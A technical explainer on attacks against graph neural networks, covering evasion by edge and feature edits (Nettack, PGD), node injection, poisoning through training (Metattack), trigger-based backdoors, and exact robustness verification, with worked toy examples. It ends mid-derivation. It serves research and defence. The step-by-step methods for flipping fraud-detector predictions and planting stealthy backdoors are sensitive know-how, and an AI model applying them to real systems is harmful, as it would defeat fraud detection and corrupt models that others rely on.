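# Adversarial perturbations and backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, and how they differ from anomalies in graph data

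## Graphs, graph neural networks and the three points at which an attacker can act

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of objects and the connections between them, such as accounts linked by payments or atoms linked by chemical bonds. It computes a representation of each object by repeatedly combining the object's features with those of its neighbours, and it uses the result to make predictions. A prediction about one object therefore depends on other objects, so an attacker who controls a few of those, or a few of the training examples, can change it. In their survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018, later revised), Sun, Dou and colleagues counted more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences within three years. Real graphs also contain irregularities that nobody planted, which make the planted ones harder to find.

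### Graphs and the two prediction tasks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. The number of edges at node $v$ is its degree, $d_v$. In most of the graphs relevant here, every node also has a list of numbers, its features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix $X$. A GNN for such a graph takes $A$ and $X$ as input. An attacker working through the data can change $A$, $X$ or, with access to the training set, the labels.

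In node classification, there is one graph, some of its nodes have known labels, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. In a payment network, for example, the nodes are accounts, the edges are payments, the features might be an account's age and usual transaction size, and the label is "honest" or "fraudulent". In graph classification, there are many graphs and each has one label. Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The label can be whether the compound inhibits bacterial growth. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) mentions this use among many others. Graph classification also requires a readout, which combines all the node representations into a single vector by taking their sum, mean or maximum, so that the order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference.

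Bahi also distinguishes two settings that papers often leave implicit. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training, such as a newly opened account or a new molecule. The meaning of "poisoning" in an experiment depends on which setting it uses.

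### What a graph convolutional network computes

The GNN that serves as the usual reference point is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is the matrix of node representations after $l$ layers, with one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. $\tilde{A} = A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from every node to itself, so that the sum includes a node's own features as well as its neighbours'. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the degrees in $\tilde{A}$, which are $d_v + 1$. Multiplying by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides gives the edge between $u$ and $v$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$ and keeps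 the values at nodes with many edges from growing too large. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Kipf and Welling used two such layers, the last ending in a softmax, a function that turns each node's outputs into probabilities over the classes. Training minimises the error on the labelled nodes alone, and there can be very few of these. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links that attack studies still use, they trained with 20 labelled papers for each of seven classes, 140 in all. With two layers, the prediction for a node depends on features and edges up to two steps away, so an attacker does not have to alter the node itself to change its prediction.

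Most of what follows from this design is already visible in a model small enough to work by hand. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, write the GCN operation as a plain average over a node's neighbourhood, which may include the node itself. Keep that average, give each node a single number $x$ as its feature, and drop the trainable weights and the nonlinearity. The score of a node is then

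$$s(v) = \frac{x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u}{d_v + 1},$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Let $v$ have the value 0.5 and two neighbours with the values +1 and −1. Its score is $(0.5 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.5/3 = 0.167$, so the model puts it in the positive class. The two neighbours cancel out and $v$'s own value decides, though at a third of its strength. (Kipf and Welling's weights give the same 0.167 as long as the two neighbours have equal degree.)

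Each neighbour contributes a share of $1/(d_v+1)$, which is a third for $v$ and a hundredth for a node with 99 neighbours. This fits the remark in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) that high-degree nodes are typically harder to attack.

### Homophily, and why averaging needs it

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or the same label. Ma and colleagues measure the homophily of a whole graph as the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label, and a graph usually counts as homophilous if this fraction is about 0.5 or higher. *Graph as a feature* (2024) gives the label homophily of a single node as the share of its neighbours that have its label. If $v$ and its +1 neighbour belong to the positive class and its −1 neighbour belongs to the negative class, the label homophily of $v$ is one half.

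The small model shows what depends on this. Suppose that nodes of the positive class have the value +1 on average and nodes of the negative class −1, with some random noise around both. A positive node with $d$ neighbours, of which a share $h$ belongs to its own class, then has an expected score of

$$\frac{1 + d\,(2h - 1)}{d + 1}.$$

With $h = 1$ this is 1 whatever the degree, and averaging gives a cleaner signal than the node's own value because the noise partly cancels. With $h = 1/2$ the neighbours contribute nothing and the score shrinks to $1/(d+1)$. With $h = 0$ and more than one neighbour the score is negative, and the model gets the class wrong because it includes the neighbours in the average. Something close to this happens in payment data without any attack on a model in the technical sense. Bahi describes how fraudulent accounts attach themselves to legitimate ones for cover.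 The averaging then erases the signal it should extract, and a carelessly designed GNN can do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges.

A trained GCN does not always need strong homophily, although *Graph as a feature* cites several works that support the common conclusion that GNNs presuppose it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every edge joins a node of one class, with value 0, to a node of the other, with value 1. Averaging over neighbours swaps the two classes' values, and the classes remain perfectly separable. They argue that a GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes to have different ones. They prove that, under this kind of regularity, an upper bound on the probability that a node's representation is far from its expected value falls exponentially with the node's degree. In their tests on real graphs,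 a carefully tuned GCN reached 68.0% accuracy on Chameleon, where only 23% of edges join nodes of the same class, against 48.1% for a neural network that used the features alone. On Squirrel, where the share is 22%, the figures were 54.5% and 31.7%.

The small model cannot use such regularity because it has no weight that training could turn negative, so it requires homophily. A trained GCN requires only a weaker condition, but an attacker can still break it. An edge that makes a node's neighbourhood untypical of its class can mislead the GCN on both homophilous graphs and heterophilous ones, whose edges mostly join unlike nodes.

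### When the attacker acts

Sun and colleagues put two of the three forms of attack into one formula. For a single graph $G$ it reads

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(c_i, \hat{G}),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_j, G'),\, y_j\big).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. It finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the error $\mathcal{L}$ of the model $f$ on the training cases $c_j$, whose true labels are $y_j$, in a graph $G'$. The left-hand part is the attack, which searches the permitted alterations $\Phi(G)$ for the altered graph $\hat{G}$ on which the trained model's error is largest. The attack is evasion if the model was trained on the unaltered graph ($G' = G$) and poisoning if it was trained on the altered graph ($G' = \hat{G}$).

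An evasion attacker leaves the model unchanged. Sun and colleagues mention credit prediction, where an applicant can disguise himself by adding a friendship link. The link has to be in the graph when the model makes its prediction, and if it is removed, the old prediction returns. Poisoning corrupts the trained parameters, so in an inductive setting the graph at test time can be clean. Ngo and colleagues use the same alteration to evaluate both attacks. They alter the graph, check whether the already trained model now misclassifies the chosen node, then retrain the model on the altered graph and check again.

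In that second check, the altered edges are still in place when the model predicts. This is normal for transductive node classification, where the model is trained and tested on the same graph. According to Sun and colleagues, most of the attacks in their survey are poisoning attacks of this kind. A result reported as "poisoning" may therefore combine the effects of damaged parameters and a disturbed input, and readers cannot separate the two from the number alone.

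A backdoor requires the attacker to act twice. In the node-level version described in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), the attacker attaches small trigger subgraphs to some nodes of the training graph before training and labels those nodes as the target class. After training, the attacker attaches a trigger in the same way to nodes of an unseen graph, and the model assigns them to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the version for graph classification works similarly, with the trigger inserted into a test graph. Triggers can consist of altered features, altered edges or both, according to *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025).

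*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) states the attacker's aim as two conditions, $g_\theta(G^\Delta) = y_{target}$ and $g_\theta(G) \approx g_{\theta'}(G)$. Here $G^\Delta$ is the graph $G$ with the trigger added, $g_\theta$ is the backdoored model and $g_{\theta'}$ is the same model after clean training. The second condition distinguishes a backdoor from cruder poisoning. If it holds, accuracy on ordinary test data looks normal, so the model's owner has no reason for suspicion.

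| Attack | When the attacker alters data | What must be present at test time | Predictions where no alteration is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | The altered edges, nodes or features | Unchanged |
| Poisoning | Before training | Nothing further, though in the transductive setting the alteration is still there | Worse, overall or for chosen nodes |
| Backdoor | Before training and again at test time | The trigger | Nearly unchanged |

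Of these, only evasion can affect the small model as it stands, because the model has nothing to train and its threshold is always zero. If training instead set the threshold where it best separated the labelled examples, poisoned examples could push it above 0.167 and move $v$ to the negative class without changing $v$'s value or edges. A backdoor needs a more flexible model than a single threshold, because the model has to treat nodes with the trigger differently without changing how it treats the others.

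### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and gradients. Gradients measure how the error responds to a small change in each input. A black-box attacker, as Sun and colleagues use the term, can only submit cases and read the answers, and so generally cannot poison the training data. This limited access can still be enough for evasion. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* cites a 2022 black-box attack on graph classifiers that finds effective alterations from the model's outputs alone.

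Much of the research assumes a grey-box attacker, whose knowledge falls between the white-box and black-box cases, but papers differ considerably on how much this attacker knows. For Ngo and colleagues, a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the data, works out the alteration on the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. In their experiments, each attack kept the same surrogate whichever model it targeted, since a real attacker may not know the target's architecture. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), a grey-box attacker has only a small part of the training data. Ngo and colleagues call the white-box assumption strong and often unrealistic, and Sun and colleagues regard attacks as more dangerous the less knowledge they need.

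Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack makes it misclassify particular nodes and may barely change overall accuracy. In a payment network, an untargeted attack could make the fraud detector useless, while a targeted one could get a single account past it. "Target" can refer to either a node or a class. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, an attack on a target node succeeds if the prediction flips to any wrong class, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a target *class* in advance. How hard a particular node is to flip depends partly on its margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other. In the small model, the score's distance from zero plays this role, and for node $v$ it is only 0.167.

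The budget limits how much the attacker may change. Ngo and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{k} |X_{uk} - X'_{uk}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the altered features and adjacency matrix, $k$ runs over the features, and the condition $u<v$ makes each undirected edge count once. A budget of $\Delta = 1$ allows the attacker to add one edge or delete one. It would equally pay for moving $v$'s value from 0.5 to −0.5, and nothing in the formula guarantees that these are equally easy to carry out or equally easy to spot. For backdoors the budget instead covers the triggers and labels the attacker may plant in the training graph.

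An anomaly is a node, edge, subgraph or graph that differs markedly from a reference population, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Anomalies and attacks can be mistaken for each other because an honest account with unusual payment partners can have the same entries in $A$ and $X$ as an account to which an attacker has added those payments.

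## Changing edges and features to fool a trained model

In evasion the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. If $T$ is the set of nodes whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil, the problem is

$$\max_{A',\,X'} \; \sum_{v \in T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(A', X')_v,\; y_v\big) \quad \text{subject to at most } \Delta \text{ changes to } A \text{ and } X.$$

In a targeted attack $T$ holds a single node, and in an untargeted one it holds every test node. The attacker is free to choose the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$. For single targets, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, use the margin with its sign reversed,

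$$\max_{c \neq y_v} \ln Z_{vc} - \ln Z_{v y_v},$$

where $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for node $v$. This quantity turns positive when a wrong class overtakes the true one.

### How many edges it takes

In the small averaging model, node $v$ has the value 0.5, one neighbour at +1, one at −1, and a score of 0.167. A single new edge to another node with the value −1 changes the score to

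$$\frac{0.5 + 1 - 1 - 1}{4} = -0.125,$$

and the prediction flips. Now take a node with the same value of 0.5 but with six neighbours at +1 and four at −1. Its score is $2.5/11 = 0.227$, not much higher than $v$'s. One edge to a −1 node lowers it to 0.125, a second to 0.038, and only the third makes it negative, at −0.036.

Each such edge subtracts 1 from the numerator, which equals $s(v)\,(d_v+1)$, so the attacker needs the smallest whole number of edges that exceeds this product. For $v$ the product is 0.5, so one edge is enough. For the node with ten neighbours it is 2.5, so the attacker needs three. A node with 99 neighbours and the same score as $v$, 0.167, would need 17. At a given score, the attacker needs more edges for a node with a higher degree. This protection disappears if the attacker's budget grows with the degree, as it does in several of the experiments below.

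Deleting an edge can work as well. If $v$ loses its +1 neighbour, its score becomes $(0.5 - 1)/2 = -0.25$.

### Why gradients mislead on edges

The standard attack on an image classifier computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient accurately predicts the effect of such small changes. In a graph, an edge is either present or absent, so the attacker has to change its value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The gradient gives only the slope at the starting value, so it may not accurately predict the effect of such a large change.

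In the small model, an attacker could treat each edge as a weight between 0 and 1 and differentiate $v$'s score with respect to it. For adding the new edge to a −1 node, the gradient implies a change of −0.389, but the true change is −0.292. For deleting the edge to the +1 neighbour, it implies −0.278, but the true change is −0.417. An attacker who ranked the two edits by gradient would therefore choose the addition, although the deletion lowers the score more. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against true changes in the loss and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign.

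Trying every combination of edits is impractical. One version of Cora used in attack studies has 2,485 nodes, so there are about 1.6 trillion ways to pick four of them as new neighbours for one target. Practical attacks either measure the effect of each edit exactly and combine edits greedily, or relax the edges into continuous weights and round them afterwards.

### Nettack's greedy search

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced, is the standard example of a greedy search. It computes exactly how each permitted edit changes the output of a simplified model, makes the best edit, and repeats.

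The simplified model is a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers. Without that nonlinearity the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores before the softmax become

$$\hat{A}^2 X W, \quad \text{with} \quad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

The attacker trains $W$ on the unaltered graph and then holds it fixed. The softmax can go too, because it leaves the difference between two classes' log-probabilities unchanged. What remains is a surrogate loss for the target $v$,

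$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq y_v} \big[\hat{A}^2 X W\big]_{vc} - \big[\hat{A}^2 X W\big]_{v y_v}.$$

To score an edge, the attacker flips it and computes this loss again. The product $XW$ does not depend on the edges, so only $v$'s row of $\hat{A}^2$ needs an update, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time. Features are simpler. The surrogate is linear in $X$, so for a given wrong class $c$ the gradient is exact, and switching on feature $i$ of node $u$ changes the loss by

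$$\big[\hat{A}^2\big]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{i y_v}\big).$$

The first factor is the weight with which $u$'s features reach $v$, and the second is how much feature $i$ favours the wrong class over the true one.

The attacker then compares the best edge edit with the best feature edit, makes whichever gives the higher loss, and rescores all candidates on the altered graph, repeating this until the budget runs out. Candidates must pass tests on the graph's degree distribution and on which features occur together. Since the search never undoes an edit, it can miss a pair of edits that raise the loss substantially only when combined.

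Nettack also distinguishes the target from the attacker nodes, whose features and edges the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes but not the target, like a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account. In the small model, an attacker who controls only $v$'s +1 neighbour can change that neighbour's value to −1, which lowers $v$'s score to $(0.5 - 1 - 1)/3 = -0.5$ without changing $v$'s own value or edges.

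### The experiments of 2018, and evasion rates since

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks and a network of political blogs, with 1,222 to 2,810 nodes each. For each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets among the correctly classified test nodes: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The surrogate model misclassified a target in Cora-ML, a citation network related to Cora, after about three edits on average. Edge edits raised the loss more than feature edits did, and combining the two raised it most.

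In the tests of transfer to other models, the number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. Direct attacks were highly successful against a GCN with fixed parameters, but the Nettack paper shows those results only as a plot. Its best-known numbers measure poisoning, because the researchers retrained the model on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after it. With influencer attacks through five neighbours, it got 67% right, slightly more than the 61% it got right when random edges were added from the target to nodes of other classes. A gradient-sign attack borrowed from image classification left 3% correct on Cora-ML but 41% on the political blogs, where Nettack left 6%.

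The attack succeeded partly because its budget was generous. If all values in the small model lie between −1 and +1, the numerator is at most $d_v + 1$, so adding $d_v + 2$ edges to −1 nodes is always enough to make it negative. As this would suggest, degree made little difference in these tests. After retraining, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with at least 100.

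Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested evasion in the strict sense in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*. They trained each model on the clean graph, kept it fixed, and attacked 1,000 random test nodes per dataset, adding as many edges to each target as it already had. They compared three attacks of their own with Nettack, which they restricted to edge edits. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after the attack, for a GCN and for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

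| Attack | Cora, GCN / GAT | Citeseer, GCN / GAT | Pubmed, GCN / GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, edges only | 90.4 / 73.9 | 83.4 / 65.0 | 96.8 / 91.1 |
| NGA: highest "link noise" | 74.7 / 46.3 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 90.7 / 74.3 |
| NMA: shortlist by link noise, then greedy | 93.6 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 63.7 | 98.0 / 88.7 |
| NMAB: the same with a broader search | 96.8 / 65.8 | 95.3 / 67.0 | 98.4 / 89.5 |

Fang and colleagues do not mention excluding nodes that the model already misclassified on the clean graph, so the attacks may not have caused all the reported misclassifications. The rates are still high, though they are lower for GAT, where the attackers had to use edges chosen by attacking a GCN or its linearised version.

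### Which edits do the most harm

The "link noise" in the table is an attempt to predict how harmful an edge will be before adding it. For a fixed target $u$ and a candidate partner $v$, Fang and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{-\sum_i (h_u)_i \log (h_v)_i}{\sqrt{|N_v| + 1}},$$

where $h_u$ and $h_v$ are a surrogate GCN's class probabilities for the two nodes and $|N_v|$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours, counting $v$ itself. The numerator is large if the surrogate assigns the two nodes to different classes with confidence. The denominator comes from the GCN's edge weights, which shrink as the partner's degree grows. Suppose that the target has three edges after the attack. A partner with two edges then enters its average with a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} = 0.289$, and a partner with 99 edges with a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$.

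The partners that NMA selected fit this picture. Almost none belonged to the target's own class. On Cora their average degree was 1.66, against 4.08 for the whole graph, and on Pubmed it was 1.15 against 4.50. The surrogate was also very sure of their classes, with an average confidence above 99% on both. An obvious strategy would be to connect the target to nodes of the class that the model considers second most likely, but on Cora only 31% of the chosen partners came from that class. (On Pubmed the share was 89%, though with three classes in all there is only one other wrong class to choose from.)

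Part of this pattern follows from the method. NMA considers only the candidates with the highest link noise, in a pool five times the size of the budget, and the link noise formula favours dissimilar partners of low degree. Better evidence for the pattern is that NMA beat Nettack against the GCN on all three datasets, although Nettack searched all permitted partners. That comparison is also flawed, because NMA's edits were chosen using a GCN and Nettack's using the linearised version. Against the linearised model, Nettack did better than NMA on Cora and Pubmed. The results also cover only added edges in homophilous graphs.

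For features, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the most harmful change in closed form. They drop the ReLU, as Nettack does, so that a feature change $\Delta X$ shifts the outputs of an $L$-layer GCN by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$. They also allow features to change continuously, with a limit $\gamma$ on the sum of the squared changes. The largest shift in the outputs then comes from

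$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every node's features move along the same direction $w_1$, the one to which the trained weights respond most strongly. How far they move depends on degree alone, in proportion to $\sqrt{d_v + 1}$, so a node with 99 edges moves five times as far as a node with three. This does not contradict the preference for low-degree partners when adding edges. A hub's features reach a great many nodes, which matters to an attacker who wants to disturb the whole graph, but each of those nodes receives them with a small weight.

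For a single target, the optimum is the product of the weight with which a node's features reach the target and the difference between the wrong and true classes in $W$. Nettack computes the same product for its feature edits. In tests on 40 correctly classified targets per dataset, Mafi and colleagues report somewhat more success than Nettack with direct feature edits. On Cora, changing one feature flipped 13.0% of the targets and changing five flipped 23.0%, compared with 8.0% and 19.5% for Nettack. Since both attacks use the same formula, the advantage presumably comes from something else, such as the weights each attack uses or the feature combinations Nettack rules out. The attack by Mafi and colleagues is also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per target compared with roughly 350 for Nettack.

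On Cora, changing five of the 1,433 features flips the model's predictions for fewer than a quarter of the target nodes, whereas adding a similar number of edges flips about nine in ten in tests by Fang and colleagues. The two studies used different targets and data splits, but a gap this large agrees with the 2018 finding that edges matter more than features.

### Relaxed edges and large graphs

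Greedy search suits a single target. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph has to coordinate many edits, and for this purpose gradients become useful again. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, describe the usual construction. A matrix $B$ records which entries of $A$ the attacker flips, and the altered graph is

$$\tilde{A} = A + (\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - 2A) \odot B,$$

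where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The bracket equals +1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one, so a 1 in $B$ adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. The attacker now lets the entries of $B$ take any value between 0 and 1 and reads each as the probability of a flip. The budget becomes a limit on the sum of these probabilities.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Foth and colleagues credit to Xu and colleagues (2019), repeatedly moves $B$ a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then projects it back to the nearest point that satisfies the budget. At the end, the attacker draws an ordinary graph from the probabilities. The gradient is reliable during the search because the attacker takes short steps and recomputes it at each one. The difficulty returns when the attacker must choose whole edges. In the small model, adding half an edge from $v$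 to a −1 node brings the score to $(0.5 + 1 - 1 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0$, but no real graph contains half an edge. The draw produces either the full edge, with a score of −0.125, or the original graph, with a score of 0.167.

The other limit is memory, because $B$ has about 389 million entries for the 19,717 nodes of Pubmed. Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues proposed in 2021, therefore works on one random block of limited size at a time.

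### Adding new nodes

Many attackers cannot edit existing accounts but can open new ones. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds a few nodes to the graph, each adding a row and a column to the adjacency matrix, and chooses their features and their edges to the original graph. The edges among the original nodes do not change. The budget has to limit both the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have.

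Injecting a node with the value −1 and an edge to $v$ has the same effect as adding an edge from $v$ to an existing −1 node, and brings the score to −0.125. In a GCN, an injected node can have a larger effect because the attacker can give it whatever features mislead the model most, rather than being limited to existing nodes. The attacker can also give it very few edges, which increases its weight in the target's average. Injected nodes look nothing like their neighbours unless the attacker is careful, so some injection attacks add a homophily constraint.

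### Attacks on whole graphs

In graph classification, the attacker tries to change the label of an entire graph, and every node can contribute to that label through the readout. The graphs are often small. Those in MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules, average about 18 nodes, so one edge is a much larger share of the input than in a citation network. Changing even one edge may be too large a change to count as an attack, because a molecule without one of its bonds is a different compound. If its true label also differs, the new prediction may be correct.

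Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, treated the search for edits as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The state is the current graph, and each action adds or deletes one edge. The program picks the edge's two endpoints one after the other, so it doesn't have to compare all possible pairs. It receives a reward at the end of the sequence, based on whether the classifier now gets the graph wrong. The method needs only the attacked model's predicted labels, so it works even though edges are discrete, and the learned policy can also work on graphs that weren't used in training. Zügner and colleagues note that the method covers neither poisoning nor feature edits, and that Dai and colleagues considered only deletions for node classification.

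Graph transformers raise a new form of the gradient problem. In those that Foth and colleagues attack, each node can draw on every other node through attention, a learned weighting. The edges enter through additional components, often positional encodings, which are vectors describing a node's place in the graph. Graphormer, one of the five models they examined, looks up a learned vector for each whole-number degree and a learned attention term for each shortest-path distance. A relaxed graph can contain a node of degree 2.3, for which the table has no entry, so the attacker gets no usable gradient. An attack might fail for this reason alone, which would not show whether the model is robust.

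Foth and colleagues replace such components with continuous versions. These must give the same results as the original model on every ordinary graph, vary continuously between graphs, and use little extra time and memory. For a degree of 2.3, the relaxed Graphormer mixes 70% of the vector for degree 2 with 30% of the vector for degree 3. To compute distances, they set each edge's length to the reciprocal of its probability, so an edge with a probability of 0.1 has a length of 10 and rarely creates a shortcut.

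With these relaxations they ran white-box evasion attacks on node classification and graph classification, and for each budget they reported the strongest of nine attacks. Some transformers were more fragile than conventional GNNs. The most striking results came from node injection on two collections of graphs that trace how news items spread on social media, where changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. Training on attacked graphs improved robustness substantially, so the fragility was not inherent to the architecture. In some settings, transformers gained more from this training than conventional GNNs did.

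### Proving that no attack exists

A successful attack proves that a node is vulnerable, but an attack may also fail because its search was poor. On Citeseer, Nettack changed a GCN's predictions for 83.4% of the target nodes, while NMAB changed 95.3% using the same number of edges, so many of the nodes that withstood Nettack were still vulnerable. Exact verification determines whether a node is vulnerable by covering every permitted change.

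In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) start from a set of fragile edges, which the attacker may add or delete. A node is robust for a budget $\Delta$ if the model gives it the same class in every graph that differs from the original by at most $\Delta$ fragile edges. The largest budget for which this holds is the node's robustness radius. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

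RobLight first treats all fragile edges as undecided. It then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the possible values of each node's representation. If no other class can overtake the predicted one within these bounds, the node is safe in all the remaining graphs. RobLight also runs the model on the nearest concrete graph, and if the prediction flips there, it has found an attack. If neither check gives an answer, it picks an undecided edge and examines the graphs with and without that edge separately. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every fragile edge.

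For the node with ten neighbours, a bound removes the need to check every set of deletions separately. There are 56 ways to delete at most two of its edges, including deleting none. Each deletion lowers the sum of 2.5 by at most 1, so the sum stays at 0.5 or above in all 56 cases. Three deletions can make the sum negative, so the radius is 2, compared with 0 for $v$.

Lu and colleagues computed the radius for the nodes of Cora with a four-layer GNN that sums over neighbours, treating citations as directed edges and allowing only deletions. Of the 2,708 nodes, 580 had a radius of 0, so deleting a single edge somewhere in the graph could change their class. Another 349 kept their class after any single deletion but not after every pair of deletions, and 315 had a radius between 2 and 7. For 1,447 nodes, or 53%, no set of deletions changed the prediction. The computation for the other 17 exceeded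 the ten-minute time limit.

These guarantees are exact, but each holds only for one trained model and one graph with fixed features. They concern the predicted class, which may be wrong. The 53% must also include nodes that deletion hardly threatens, because the average node in this version of Cora has only two incoming edges. Adding edges is generally the stronger attack, according to earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite, but the node-level experiments with RobLight did not include it. In the small model, a node with the value 0.5 and no edges is safe from deletions, yet one new edge to a −1 node lowers its score from 0.5 to −0.25.

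## Poisoning the graph a model is trained on

An evasion attacker looks for a graph that a finished model gets wrong. A poisoning attacker has to anticipate which model will come out of training on the altered graph, because that model decides whether the attack has worked. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat this as a two-level problem. For changes to edges, the poisoning case of the general attack formula becomes

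$$\max_{\hat{A} \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(f_{\theta^*(\hat{A})}(\hat{A})\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*(\hat{A}) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{A})\big).$$

Every candidate graph has its own trained parameters $\theta^*(\hat{A})$, so judging a candidate properly means training a model on it.

Adding a trained threshold to the small averaging model shows how poisoning differs from evasion. Suppose that training sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the labelled positive and labelled negative nodes, and that each class has one labelled node. Node $p$ has the value +1 and one neighbour at +1, so it scores 1. Node $q$ has the value −1 and one neighbour at −1, so it scores −1. The threshold is 0, and $v$, with its score of 0.167, is classified as positive. Now the attacker adds an edge between $q$ and an unlabelled node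 with the value +1. The score of $q$ rises to $(-1 - 1 + 1)/3 = -0.333$, training moves the threshold to $(1 - 0.333)/2 = 0.333$, and $v$ is classified as negative, although its value and edges have not changed. Other unlabelled nodes that score between 0 and 0.333 also switch to negative, so a single added edge at a labelled node can change many predictions.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

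Zügner and Günnemann's method, which later papers call Metattack, is an untargeted grey-box attack. The attacker has all the data except the test labels and uses a surrogate model that is nearly the same linearised GCN as Nettack's.

Because those labels are missing, the attacker replaces $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ with a substitute, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$. One variant, Meta-Train, maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model with a high training error will probably also do badly on other nodes. The other, Meta-Self, first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and then uses its predictions for the unlabelled nodes in place of the true labels.

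Training by gradient descent is a chain of $T$ small updates,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and every link in the chain depends on $A$. Writing the chain out in full ("unrolling" it) lets the attacker differentiate the final loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{uv}}.$$

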